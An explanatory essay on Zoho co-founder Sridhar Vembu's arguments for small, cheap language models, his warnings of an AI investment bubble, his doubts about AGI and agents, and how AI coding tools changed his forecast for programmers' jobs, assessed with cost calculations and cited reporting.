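# Sridhar Vembu's doubts about AI hype, AGI and the AI investment bubble

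## Who Vembu is, and his case for small models from 2023 on

Sridhar Vembu is an Indian engineer and businessman who co-founded Zoho, a software company based in Chennai. Zoho sells subscriptions to business software for tasks such as tracking customers, sending email and keeping accounts. When it launched its own AI models in July 2025, it had 55 applications and 130 million users, according to Constellation Research's *Zoho makes big AI move with launch of Zia LLM*. The company is private and has never taken venture capital, so it pays for its AI work out of its own earnings. Vembu was chief executive until January 2025, when he became chief scientist to focus on research and development. His brother Mani Vembu is Zoho's CEO.

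Vembu posts often on X, and the Indian press reports much of what he writes. Since 2023 he has argued that small, cheap AI models are enough for most work, and Zoho has built products based on that view. In February 2025 he began calling AI overhyped and its financing a bubble, and in 2026 he started telling programmers to prepare for other work.

Vembu's arguments concern large language models (LLMs), the systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals. A developer trains an LLM on huge amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, then tunes it to answer questions, write and program. A model's size usually means its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, and a "small" model here has roughly 1 to 10 billion. Scaling means improving models by using more parameters, more data and more computing power. Some of the people who pay for scaling hope it will lead to artificial general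 intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people at most mental work. Vembu has used the term more strictly, for AI that is superhuman in every dimension.

### From talent to electricity

On 16 December 2023 Vembu spoke at an AI conference in Bengaluru. "With 7 billion parameters, we can do a lot," he said, as Vijay Anand reported for the news site Storyboard18. GPT-3, the 2020 OpenAI model from which ChatGPT descends, has 175 billion. Vembu had in mind models for a single field, such as health care, where he said Zoho had an edge. He did not think money was India's main problem. He expected the shortage of AI chips to ease because AMD had begun to compete in that market, and after that "it's a matter of getting the talent capital". He also warned of "digital colonisation", meaning that a country that relies on foreign platforms such as WhatsApp could lose them in a crisis.

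A year later the Chinese company DeepSeek gave believers in cheap AI their best-known example. Its R1 model, released in January 2025, came close to the leading American models on reasoning problems, and DeepSeek reported training costs far below theirs. Vembu gave a speech titled "After DeepSeek" the following month. But R1 has 671 billion parameters, so although it supports the idea that good engineering can make AI much cheaper, it doesn't show that 7 billion parameters are enough.

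By October 2025 Vembu had shifted his emphasis to electricity. He wrote on X that bills in Athens, Georgia, had gone up 60% since 2023 because of new AI data centres, and that even if India could buy the chips, "We cannot afford the electricity bill." He said India would have to "fundamentally rethink the computational aspect of AI". Storyboard18's *Zoho’s Sridhar Vembu flags AI’s growing energy burden* (2025) misreports the figure in its opening summary as a 60% rise for the whole United States. One city's bills are weak evidence of the effect of data centres, because fuel prices and grid repairs also affect them. His broader concern about rising electricity use is better supported. Business Today cites a projection that data centres worldwide will use nearly twice as much electricity by 2030, but part of that growth comes from more people using AI, which smaller models would not stop.

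In February 2026 he advised India to stay out of what he called a "$50 billion, 100 billion game". The same month he praised Sarvam AI, a Bengaluru start-up that builds models for Indian languages, for showing that "world-class AI can be done much more affordably and sustainably", as Business Today reported. He then spoke at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, where he predicted that AI would create new jobs and that smaller models would be the norm in India. He said these models were "unglamorous right now, but they get the job done", and added, according to Lokmat Times' *India investing in small AI models for resource efficiency* (2026), "then we'll scale up over time as the costs decline." This suggests he saw small models as a starting point for a country with limited money, not as a permanent choice.

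### What size costs

A small model needs less computation and memory because it has fewer parameters. To produce one token, which is a word or part of one, a model performs about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. At the common 16-bit precision, each parameter also takes up 2 bytes of memory.

| Parameters | Operations per token | Memory for the parameters |
|---|---|---|
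| 1.3 billion | 2.6 billion | 2.6 GB |
| 7 billion | 14 billion | 14 GB |
| 32 billion | 64 billion | 64 GB |
| 200 billion | 400 billion | 400 GB |
| 1 trillion | 2 trillion | 2 TB |

A trillion-parameter model that uses all its parameters thus needs about 143 times the computation and memory of a 7-billion-parameter one. An H100, the Nvidia chip on which Zoho trained its models, has 80 GB of memory. The smaller model fits on one H100 with plenty of room left, while the larger model's parameters alone fill 25, leaving no memory for running it.

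The gap in computation is often narrower than the parameter counts suggest, because many large models activate only some of their parameters for each token. Their designers divide the network into blocks called experts, and a small component picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek's R1 activates about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters, so it needs about 74 billion operations per token. That is about 5 times the work of a 7-billion-parameter model, rather than the 96 times implied by the full count. The memory gap does not narrow in the same way, because every expert has to be available in case it is picked for the next token. A company that wants to run AI on a single machine in its own building therefore gains a lot from a small model. The advantage is smaller against a provider with a large cluster, which can spread the cost of that memory over thousands of customers.

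A low cost per token also doesn't guarantee a low cost for a finished piece of work, which is what the customer wants. If a small model needs five attempts, or an employee has to repair the result, most of the saving is gone. The argument is strongest for routine jobs that a small model gets right the first time, and business software has many of these.

### Zoho's own models

Zoho acted on this reasoning on 17 July 2025, when it announced Zia LLM, a family of three models with 1.3, 2.6 and 7 billion parameters. Zoho says in its launch release that it trained each model separately for work inside its own products, such as extracting data from documents, summarising and generating code.

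Raju Vegesna, Zoho's chief evangelist, explained the method in The Daily Upside's *Why Zoho Built its Own Proprietary Language Model*. The system estimates each request's complexity, then sends simple requests to the smallest model and harder ones to a bigger model. As a hypothetical example, suppose the 1.3-billion-parameter model handles 80% of tokens, the 2.6-billion one 15% and the 7-billion one 5%. The average token then passes through 1.78 billion parameters and requires about 3.6 billion operations, about a quarter of what it would require if everything went to the largest model. The saving depends on sorting requests correctly. If the system classifies a hard request as simple, the customer gets a poor answer or Zoho pays for a second try.

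Training was cheap as well. Zoho reports on its product page, *Zia LLM*, that it trained the final 7-billion-parameter model on 128 H100 chips for 50 days, or 153,600 chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $2 to $3 per chip-hour, that would cost about $300,000 to $460,000, excluding salaries, data and failed attempts. A frontier model, one of the most capable at a given time, can cost more than $1 billion to train, according to Shaastra's *Why AI is thinking small* (2026).

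In *Zoho Joins Major AI Players by Launching Zia LLM*, an analyst's note that Zoho hosts, Bellamkonda puts Zoho's 7-billion-parameter model on a par with Meta's Llama 2 of the same size and close to the 8-billion Llama 3. Meta had released those two in July 2023 and April 2024 for anyone to download, so on these benchmarks Zoho had spent its effort catching up with models it could have had for free. Zoho gave other reasons for building its own. Vegesna told Constellation Research that the company does not like "black boxes" and that some customers do not want to rely on other firms' models. Those are decent reasons for owning a model, but they would apply just as well to a large one.

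Zoho did plan to build larger models. Bellamkonda reported a 32-billion-parameter model for 2025, and Vegesna spoke to The Daily Upside, in an undated interview, of adding a 200-billion one "by early next year". At the end of June 2026, Zoho's product page still listed only the original three sizes and marked the 7-billion model "coming soon", although the company had promised general availability for the end of 2025. The page may be out of date, and Zoho may be using larger models privately, but there is no sign that it has publicly released either the 32-billion or the 200-billion model.

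Since then the company has focused on lowering the cost of using AI, regardless of who made the model. In September 2026 it launched Zia Chat, a single AI interface to its applications that lets customers choose which models run behind it. Vembu said at the briefing that "our goal is to commoditise intelligence", so that customers need not spend heavily on tokens (Business Standard, *Zoho launches Zia Chat, enters vertical SaaS with seven industry apps*, 2026). Zoho has also designed its own server, Nathu La, which it says cuts power consumption by 12–18% (Eco News, *Zoho Corporation Unveils Nathu La, a Designed-in-House Server*, 2026). That saving is useful for a company with its own data centres, but it is far from the rethinking of computation that Vembu asked for in 2025, and choosing a smaller model saves far more.

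### Too expensive, or no longer improving?

Vembu thinks India should avoid giant models because scaling takes too much money and energy. He seems never to have said that scaling has stopped making models better, and his remark at the summit about scaling up later would make little sense if he thought so.

The cost view has good support in the research that made scaling popular. That research measures loss, which is how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) takes the figures that OpenAI published in 2020 and turns them round, so that accuracy *a* is 1 divided by the loss. The computing power *C* that a developer needs is then

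*C* = *k* · *a*²⁰

where *k* is a constant. Doubling the accuracy takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times the computing power. For the number of parameters the exponent is 13, and doubling the accuracy takes about 8,000 times as many. Better algorithms bring the bill down every year, but they do so by shrinking *k*, and the exponent stays where it was.

Forethought also gives the best reply to this. A small gain in accuracy can make a model able to do a job it couldn't do before, so the money it earns may grow much faster than its accuracy. A lab that hopes to automate a large share of the world's work can therefore rationally pay for the million-fold increase, but a company that sells invoicing software probably can't. On these grounds, Vembu's advice looks sound for Zoho, but much less obviously so for a country of 1.4 billion people.

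Recent evidence strongly suggests that models are still improving. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's internal record of loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same body of OpenAI's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), researchers at METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the data. Until early 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year, and after a break in February 2026 it fell by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options between which the model is choosing, went from shrinking by 2% a year to shrinking by 14%. Under the scaling formula, steady growth in computing power would have made the loss fall a little more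 slowly each year.

This may not be a new trend. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI failed for two years to scale up this stage of training, then solved the problem in 2026 and got the gains from two years of research at once. I find this plausible. If so, the steep line may not last. Progress before 2026 would also have been slow partly because OpenAI was not scaling, so that slowness is hardly evidence against scaling.

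None of this tests the cost view, because METR's chart plots loss against release dates and leaves out how much money or electricity each model required. Loss also misses much of what makes current models useful. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, shows that the loss of Anthropic's models has also fallen over time, but says the measure doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns to solve problems and write code. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes, for example, that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, and that much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

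Improvements of that sort are better news for Vembu, since developers can apply them without adding parameters. Better data is another such improvement. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of public training recipes and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. They used tiny models and fairly easy test questions, so applying their results to frontier models calls for caution, though less is needed for models like Zoho's. Models of 7 billion parameters can keep improving for years, but large models gain from the same discoveries, so this does little to narrow the gap between them.

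### The pull towards larger models

In India, the dispute has often been about whether to train language models at all. Nandan Nilekani, the co-founder of Infosys, has argued that the country should not spend its money on this. Naveen Ashish and Jaijit Bhattacharya answer him in *Why India Must Build Its Own Language Models*, published in Outlook Business. They argue that imported models will always fall short on India's languages and health care. Their position is close to Vembu's, since they want efficient models and see no need to match the American companies on size. But one technique they recommend is distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a large "teacher" model, which somebody has to build first. Zoho says it trained Zia from scratch, so this problem does not directly apply to it, but a country that relied on distilled models would still depend on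 whoever owned the large ones.

The Indian government has backed models larger than the 7-billion-parameter one Vembu talked about in 2023. *India Pushes to Build Indigenous AI* reports that the technology ministry called for proposals ten days after DeepSeek released R1, received 67, and in April 2025 announced that it would sponsor six large-scale models. It chose Sarvam to build one with 70 billion parameters. At the February 2026 summit, Sarvam showed models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, according to ICAI's *India’s Sovereign AI Surge*. Vembu holds up Sarvam as proof of lean AI, but these models are about 4 and 15 times the size of the one he talked about. The larger one is also well over Shaastra's 40-billion limit for small models. Sarvam may still be frugal compared with the American labs, but its models aren't evidence that 7 billion parameters are enough.

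The government has not settled on one size either. Makhana Mornings' *India’s new AI models put language coverage and offline use in focus* (2026) reports that the government's IndiaAI Mission released three models on 3 November 2026. EKA-1 has 26.3 billion parameters and covers all 22 of India's scheduled languages, while the two small models, Dhīr 2B and 5B, cover ten.

In June 2026, the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to its Mythos and Fable models, which gave both camps a new argument. Shaastra reports that some in India concluded that the country should put small models first and stop depending on a few companies abroad. But the order also supports building large models in India, if the country cannot count on renting the best ones and small models cannot do the hardest work. Neither argument depends on how long the order lasts, because the American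 government could cut off access again.

Vembu had warned of something like this in Bengaluru in 2023, and he reacted sharply, writing "Globalisation is dead" and "Technology is the ultimate weapon." But he went beyond his case for small models. Kanchwala reports in *'India Must Focus On Building Entire Technology Stack, Not Just AI Models'* that he called for a national effort at every layer of technology, from basic components to frontier models, and pointed out that many of the lower layers cost far less than AI. His call for frontier models is hard to reconcile with staying out of the $100 billion game, unless he expects the cost of entry to fall.

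He does seem to expect that. In October 2026 he said that India was strong in writing and verifying code, and that it could build tools around that strength and train cheaper models as AI became a commodity (webindia123, *Cheaper cost for superintelligence could empower cyber attackers, but also strengthen defence*, 2026). Waiting for prices to drop is a reasonable plan for a latecomer with little capital. But it depends on American and Chinese companies continuing to pay for the expensive research, and on enough of the results reaching India in the meantime.

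## His doubts about AGI, AI agents and the AI boom in 2025

Vembu doubts that the companies paying for this expensive research will earn their money back. When he calls the AI boom a bubble, he means that investors are paying prices that later earnings will not justify. This can happen even when a technology works, as Vembu thinks AI does. He questions how soon it will do what its promoters promise and who will pay for it in the meantime.

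### The posts of 24 February 2025

He set out most of this position in two posts on X on 24 February 2025. According to Business Today's *'AI bubble might be deflating'* (2025), he wrote that corporate customers and analysts were "not terribly excited" about AI and were right to be in a "prove it to me" mode. Vembu sells software to such customers, so he was well placed to know their mood. He also had a reason to welcome their caution, since Zoho was still five months from launching its own models.

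He then gave two signs that the bubble was deflating: Microsoft had reportedly cancelled leases on American data centres, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had warned against over-optimism about AGI.

The lease report came from the brokerage TD Cowen, whose analysts had heard from suppliers that Microsoft had cancelled "a couple of hundred megawatts" of capacity and let agreements for more than a gigawatt expire. They thought Microsoft might have more capacity than it needed, but stressed that this was only their interpretation. *Microsoft cancels leases for AI data centers, analyst says* (Vlastelica and Purnell, 2025) reports that on the day of Vembu's posts, the analysts published a second note attributing the pullback to OpenAI's move towards other suppliers such as Oracle and calling the overall effect on demand "net neutral". The same day, Microsoft repeated that it would spend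 over $80 billion on infrastructure that fiscal year.

A month later, TD Cowen found that Google had taken up capacity Microsoft gave up abroad and Meta had done the same in the United States, according to Fidelity's *Microsoft pulls back from more data center leases in US and Europe*. Since other companies took up the capacity, demand hadn't fallen, and the first of Vembu's two signs was a poor one.

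Vembu also listed seven business uses of AI that he accepted as real. Mukesh (2025), in *'I Prefer Working Down In The Trenches'*, gives the list in full:

1. converting speech to text and back, recognising images, and checking identity by face or voice
2. extracting text and data from images and PDFs
3. detecting spam, phishing and fraud
4. analysing security threats
5. finding patterns in financial, legal, medical, engineering and other data
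6. helping programmers by generating code, especially for user interfaces, and finding bugs
7. producing marketing material, which becomes "AI slop" if people overdo it

He pointed out that many of these are older than LLMs, and engineers used to call the field machine learning. A company could get a lot out of most of the list without the models that investors were excited about.

The fourth, fifth and sixth uses excited him most, especially programming. He thought programming tools might develop into AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks on their own using tools such as a code editor or a browser. He called autonomous agents "the holy grail but vastly overhyped" and compared them to self-driving cars, which had also been overhyped but where engineers "in the trenches" were making progress.

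Self-driving cars arrived years later than their makers had promised, but by February 2025 Waymo was carrying paying passengers without a driver in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. By this comparison, Vembu was predicting a delay rather than failure, though he didn't say how long the delay would be.

### What Nadella said about AGI, and what Vembu has said

Nadella had made his remarks that month in a podcast interview, *Satya Nadella*. Patel asked him what Microsoft would do if its AI revenue, then $13 billion a year, grew tenfold in four years. Nadella replied that the industry was getting ahead of itself with "all this AGI hype". He called companies' self-declared AGI milestones "nonsensical benchmark hacking" and said the real test was whether the world economy grew by 10% a year.

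Patel pointed out that 10% growth would add about $10 trillion a year to a world economy of $100 trillion. He asked why Nadella, if he thought that was possible, was spending $80 billion and not $800 billion. Nadella answered that supply and demand have to match at some point, so he watched how much customers were paying to use the models before he built more. He expected the industry to build too much and looked forward to it, because Microsoft would be renting capacity in 2027 and 2028 and the glut would lower prices.

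This supports Vembu's view of the financing better than the cancelled leases do. But Nadella also said the need for computing power would grow exponentially, because one person can start an agent that runs many programs, which then run more. He expected some builders to lose money even as the market kept growing.

Nadella objected mainly to the concept of AGI. Patel asked whether AI would one day automate everything a person can do at a computer. Nadella said that today's knowledge work "could probably be automated", but that people would then move on to new mental work, such as managing their agents. Patel asked whether AI would learn to do that as well. Nadella said it might, and that there would then be a third kind of work. Patel countered that horses did not find millions of new jobs after the car arrived. Nadella was not arguing that AI would stop improving, and his interview does not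 support that view.

Vembu has made few statements about AGI. In the February post, he defined it strictly as AI that is superhuman in every dimension, so a single weakness disqualifies a system. An AI could replace most office workers and still not meet this definition. Doubting AGI in this sense is easy, and it has little bearing on how many jobs AI will take or how much money it will make.

Vembu seems never to have given a date for AGI, or a technical argument that LLMs cannot lead to it. The closest he came to a forecast was in an interview with the broadcaster CNBC-TV18 on 13 October 2025, when he said that AI "could be transformative over the next 10-15 years", as TelecomTalk reported. He was talking about AI in general, which would not have to be superhuman to be transformative in that time.

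He had sounded more alarmed in 2023. That March the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, called on AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. On 3 April Vembu published an open letter with Rajiv Kumar, a former vice-chairman of the government think tank NITI Aayog, and Sharad Sharma, co-founder of the software industry group iSPIRT. They warned that powerful AI could have "chaotic – and potentially catastrophic – consequences for humanity". They wanted India to use the six months to draw up its own AI plan, according to ThePrint's *Several organisations call for debate to create blueprint*. They also hoped AI would let a young country skip stages of growth, but warned that it could put millions of jobs at risk "almost overnight", as quoted in Metro Vaartha's *Eminent faces warn of catastrophic consequences of AI for humanity*.

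On Twitter, Vembu then imagined a "magical AI" that produced all goods and services without human labour. This "need not be bad for us", he wrote, since nobody complains that air is free. But people without jobs would have no income to buy the goods, so the outcome would depend on who owned the AI and whether they could charge rent. He proposed making AI companies open up their technology, writing, "No monopolies, no toll gates!" (Inc42's *AI Could Be Potentially Catastrophic, Need Regulation To Tame It*).

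Some secondary reports also credit Vembu with comparing AI to nuclear weapons and cloning in 2023. There seems to be no first-hand record of this, and the comparison does not appear in any of these three news reports, so it is safer not to rely on it.

Vembu's warnings of 2023 and his scepticism of 2025 are compatible, because a person can think that a technology may upend society and also that investors are paying too much for it too early. By July 2026 he was calling AI the "only technology that will matter", on the grounds that it would eventually reinvent all the others, according to Hindustan Times' *Zoho's Sridhar Vembu says AI is the 'only technology that will matter'* (2026). In October 2026 webindia123 reported his views on the falling cost of "super intelligence", though the phrase may be the reporter's.

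### Slow returns and a coming bust

In August 2025, Vembu described himself as a "moderate to heavy" AI user who switched between six chatbots, had cut his web searches by 80% and got the models to criticise each other's answers. He also promised to revise his opinion "if and when facts change on the ground", as NDTV's *Unwise For A Human To Copy Paste AI Text* (2025) reported.

In September he responded to news of slowing AI adoption by writing "Good things take time" in a post on X. NewsBytes reported the post without naming the data he was answering, but they were probably the figures then in the business press. Lichtenberg (2025), in *‘Human skills’ are at a premium again*, reported that an MIT survey had found 95% of generative AI pilots at large companies were failing. The article also reported that AI use among American firms with more than 250 employees had dropped from a peak of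 14% earlier in the year to 12% by late summer.

The second figure comes from a fortnightly Census Bureau survey of more than 1.2 million firms. The bureau asks whether a business has used AI in the past two weeks to help produce goods or services, so an employee who uses a chatbot to draft emails may not count. The drop appears not to have lasted. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, 2026) cites Census figures showing that a quarter of all US businesses now use AI. The two numbers cover different groups of firms, but small firms had been using AI less than large ones, which makes the later figure more impressive. It supports Vembu's remark about patience more than the headlines he was responding to.

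He was blunter in October, when the news site Moneycontrol asked whether AI was in a bubble and he said "Definitely". People who disagreed with him argued that productivity gains would justify the trillions in investment, but he asked, "But why aren't they there already?" Given how much companies had invested, he expected dramatic gains in knowledge work and saw only some. He also complained to CNBC-TV18 the same day about "round-tripping", usually called circular financing, in which a supplier invests in a customer that spends the money on the supplier's products. TelecomTalk reported both interviews.

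His question has a reasonable answer. In his February interview Nadella had called process change "the real issue" in getting companies to use AI. He gave the example of how multinationals used to make forecasts, by sending faxes and memos round their offices until someone had gathered all the numbers. A spreadsheet is of little use to such a company until the company reorganises its work around it. If AI is similar, the gains will arrive some years after the spending. That delay would still be a problem for investors who have borrowed to pay for the chips, because they have to repay the loans on schedule.

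In an interview with the news agency ANI on 12 November 2025, Vembu said there were "two, three trillion-dollar investment commitments" and not even enough revenue to pay for them, "leave alone profit" (ANI's *AI hype is cooling off, then real value will emerge* (2025)).

A rough calculation shows what he meant. If companies spend $2.5 trillion, the middle of his range, on buildings and chips that last six years on average, they have to recover about $417 billion a year before paying for electricity, staff or interest. Microsoft's AI revenue at the start of 2025 was far smaller, at $13 billion, though that was only one company's. But comparing the whole sum with current revenue overstates the gap, because companies spread such commitments over several years and their revenue grows in the meantime.

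He also told ANI that the hype was "cooling off". He pointed to a fall in American technology shares the week before and to reports that OpenAI executives had discussed a government backstop, a state guarantee in case the company could not pay its debts. He was glad that Zoho was not listed on a stock exchange, because its shares "would have gone to the moon and then crashed".

He expected a bust next, followed by real value, as with the internet, which he said "really took off" only after the dot-com crash. He had made the same argument in February about the optical-fibre bubble, saying that Wall Street throws money at a technology, gets tired and walks away, and then "the real engineers get excited". He gave his own fibre connection in a remote village as an example.

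His account simplifies the history a little. Amazon and Google both started before the crash, and the internet was growing quickly throughout. Fibre cable in the ground can also carry traffic for decades, and engineers can increase its capacity by replacing the equipment at each end. AI chips, by contrast, lose much of their value within a few years as better ones appear. If AI investors walked away, they would leave behind buildings, power connections and a lot of knowledge, but the chips, their most expensive purchase, would soon be out of date, so engineers who wanted to profit from the bust, as Vembu hopes to, would have to act quickly.

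### How the claims have held up

His claim about agents was fair when he made it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written in January 2025 that the first agents might join the workforce that year. In October, *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested agents on freelance projects that clients had paid for. The best agent's work was at least as good as a human professional's on 2.5% of the projects.

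Thirteen months later, Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score, 41.3%, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026). Agents still fail on more than half of the projects, so AGI in Vembu's sense has not arrived, but few people who heard "vastly overhyped" in February 2025 would have expected such a large rise.

METR's measurements support the same conclusion. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. It calls this length the model's time horizon. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks (METR, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly…*).

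Success half the time would be useless in a car, and Vembu's comparison is strongest on this point. Suppose an agent is equally likely to go wrong at every moment of a task. Its chance of finishing a task of length *t* is then

*P* = 0.5^(*t*/*H*)

where *H* is its time horizon. Under that simple assumption, the longest tasks it can do at different levels of reliability are:

| Chance of success | Horizon of 1 hour | Horizon of 27 hours |
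|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 hour | 27 hours |
| 90% | 9 minutes | 4 hours |
| 99% | 52 seconds | 23 minutes |

A company that needs an agent to be right 99 times out of 100 can therefore trust it with far less than the headline figure suggests. But programmers can test code before they use it and run the agent again if the code fails, which passengers can't do with a car. This probably explains much of why agents improved so much faster than the comparison implied, and why they did so in programming, the use that had excited Vembu most. He soon noticed this progress, and by 2026 coding tools had changed his mind about programmers' jobs.

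The evidence on business customers supports him much more. McKinsey (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, found that the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37%. Nearly two-thirds of companies did not report even a small effect, eighteen months after he said that customers were waiting for proof. The figure doesn't measure the size of the effects, however, so companies that already benefited may be benefiting more. Competition can also hide real gains, because if every firm in an industry saves money with AI, they may all cut their prices and end up with the same profits as before. That would benefit their customers but wouldn't help the firms pay for more AI.

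Vembu was wrong both times he said the AI boom was deflating. Spending on AI rose after his posts of February 2025, and by November he was talking about commitments of two to three trillion dollars. It rose again after he told ANI that the hype was cooling. In June 2026 he was still warning of a bubble in the multi-trillion-dollar build-out of data centres, according to Rediff's *Sridhar Vembu On Why Zoho Won't Chase AI Investment Bubble* (2026). He had based each claim of deflation on a few days of news, first about one company's leases and then about share prices, and neither was much of a guide to what the industry would spend.

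Vembu may still be right about the bubble even if his warning was early. Alan Greenspan, then head of the US central bank, warned of "irrational exuberance" in the stock market in December 1996, more than three years before the dot-com crash. But Vembu has never said when the bust will come or how large it will be, so only the companies' later earnings can show whether he is right.

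## How coding tools changed his forecast for programmers' jobs, 2025 to spring 2026

Vembu expected AI to take work from programmers even while he was calling it overhyped. On 18 May 2025 he wrote on X that LLMs, combined with better tools, "could destroy a lot of software jobs" (Deccan Herald, *LLMs, tooling could destroy a lot of software jobs*, 2025). Programmers earned more than mechanical engineers, chemists or schoolteachers, and he said he had often told his staff that this was "not some birthright". He said Zoho could not assume that customers would always pay for its products either, and that people who think they are safe from disruption are the most likely to suffer it (NDTV, *Zoho's Sridhar Vembu To Software Engineers*).

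An employer stands to gain from saying this, since staff who expect less are cheaper to keep. But he also had a technical reason. In March 2025 he agreed with people who said AI would write 90% of code, because he thought 90% of what programmers write is boilerplate, the routine code that every project needs. He used the distinction between essential and accidental complexity from Fred Brooks's book *The Mythical Man-Month*. Essential complexity comes from the problem itself, such as the tax rules an accounting program must follow. Accidental complexity comes from the tools, such as the code that moves a figure from a screen into a database. Vembu thought AI was removing the accidental complexity and leaving the essential complexity to people, according to Business Today's *'90% of what programmers write…'* (2025). He did not know whether AI could find new patterns, which he said takes "taste".

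In August he said that someone has to check AI-generated code for security, privacy and compliance, and that this work was "neither easy nor fun" and could cancel out the time saved. Business Today's *'AI may slow us down'* (2025) quotes him as saying that programmers who skipped it were failing at their job.

By the end of the year he sounded less worried. He told Fortune India, in *ZOHO'S AI GAMBIT* (December 2025), that six months earlier the hype had been that AI would take all the software jobs, and that this had now "cooled off a little bit". He had been giving his own warning six months earlier, but he wasn't contradicting himself, because he had said "a lot" of jobs, not all of them. He was also leading a team of 40 that aimed for a tenfold gain in productivity, which would threaten plenty of jobs if it succeeded.

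### Garry Tan's prediction

In early December 2025 Garry Tan, president of the American start-up investor Y Combinator, predicted that Zoho would be the first company to lose its business to "vibe coding", in which people describe a program in ordinary words and AI writes it. Tan asked why anyone would pay $30 per employee per month for bundled software when staff without technical training could soon build their own in a weekend.

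Vembu replied that Zoho's customer numbers were growing by more than 50% and asked why nobody had yet vibe-coded an email service, a spreadsheet or an accounting app. He accused Tan of passing on "tech debt", the later work of repairing hasty code, to whoever buys his start-ups. He also offered to bet that Zoho would "outshine and outlast" those start-ups, as Kanchwala (2025) reported in *Zoho Will Be First To Go Obsolete*.

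The growth figure is weak evidence, because Tan was talking about the near future. Vembu's point about repairs is stronger, as a rough calculation shows. At Tan's price, a firm with 20 employees pays $7,200 a year. If one employee who costs the firm $60,000 a year spends 12% of her time keeping the home-made replacement running, the firm saves nothing. A firm with 1,000 employees pays $360,000 and could hire several programmers for that, so the home-made replacements Tan describes are more of a threat to Zoho among its larger customers.

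Zoho sells subscriptions, so it has an obvious commercial interest in doubting Tan. Its executives and marketing make the same case as Vembu. Vijay Sundaram, its chief strategy officer, argues that subscription software moved risk from customers to vendors and asks how many customers would want that risk back, according to Constellation Research's *Zoho just delivered the best SaaS defense vs. AI*. An article on Zoho's site suggests that engineering teams may keep vibe coding to low-risk work such as prototypes. Tan has a commercial interest too, since Y Combinator makes money when start-ups take business from established companies. Vembu's later statements deserve more trust on this point, because within two months he was praising AI coding in terms that worked against his own company's sales pitch.

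### Opus 4.5 and the machine looms

Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and many programmers noticed a sudden improvement. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes a widely read blog, called that month's models an "inflection point" that made it possible to tackle much harder coding problems. In the essay *November Inflection* (2026), a programmer with almost four decades of experience reports last writing code by hand in late 2025. Vembu probably gave his Fortune India interview before he had seen much of this improvement.

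His own reports from Zoho soon became more enthusiastic. By 12 December, he had described an experienced engineer who could ship features in a day that would once have taken three weeks (Jain, 2025, *AI helping Zoho engineers deliver weeks of work in a day*). The engineer, who worked on user interfaces, set out the structure, had the AI fill in the details, and then checked the result. Business Today (2025) reported that Zoho did not make anyone use the tools and that Vembu still required engineers to "take full responsibility" for the code.

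Vembu's team also examined C++ code that Opus 4.5 had written. Vembu called it "needlessly verbose" and said he was "impressed and not Super Awed", according to an undated Telecom Live report, *Zoho’s Sridhar Vembu points AI-generated code is ‘needlessly verbose’*. People have to review and maintain every extra line, and he had already said that reviewing could use up the gains. PVS-Studio's *Let's check vibe code that acts like optimized C++* (2026) was harsher. It examined a different piece of C++ from the same model, a small library that turns text into web pages, and called it "a mess". However, PVS-Studio sells tools for finding faults in code, and it examined only this one project.

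On 8 January 2026 Vembu described his awe at a security tool for assembly and machine code, the low-level instructions that a processor runs. An engineer on his research team had shown it to him the day before. The engineer had built it in his spare time over the past month without Vembu's knowledge, according to the text of the post in Storyboard18. Vembu thought a team of three or four would have needed at least a year. The engineer had been lukewarm about AI-generated code until he tried Opus 4.5, according to Business Today's *‘Machine looms have arrived’* (2026).

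Vembu concluded that "powerful machine looms have arrived for software development", with programmers in the position of handloom weavers. NDTV's *I Was Blown Away* also quotes him as saying he was under pressure as chief scientist. The comparison is bleak for current programmers. In Britain, power looms made cloth so cheap that demand soared and the mills hired many workers to run the machines, but most handloom weavers lost their livelihoods.

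He soon wrote that juniors would lose out first, because AI lets senior architects get more done and companies then need fewer juniors. But without juniors, he warned, nobody would be learning to become an architect. Business Today's *‘At what cost?’* (2026) reported this on 10 January, along with his advice that newcomers become experts in a specialised field. Each company has a reason to leave the training to others, because a junior it trains can take the skill to a competitor, so the shortage of architects he feared could happen even if every company expected it.

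### The compiler and "alternative livelihoods"

On 6 February 2026 he went further and wrote that people who depend on writing code for a living should "start considering alternative livelihoods". He added, "I include myself in this," and said he wrote "with calm acceptance and embrace" and without panic. Kanchwala (2026) noted that the post came just after Indian IT shares fell sharply on Anthropic's launch of coding plugins.

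Vembu gave two examples. One was an app for the Bhagavad Gita, a Hindu scripture, made by someone who had not known how to code, according to NDTV's *'Start Considering Alternative Livelihoods'*. Tan had been talking about this kind of amateur project two months earlier, though such an app is much simpler than accounting software. The other example was a C compiler that Anthropic had built with Claude, which Vembu called "not an easy engineering feat at all".

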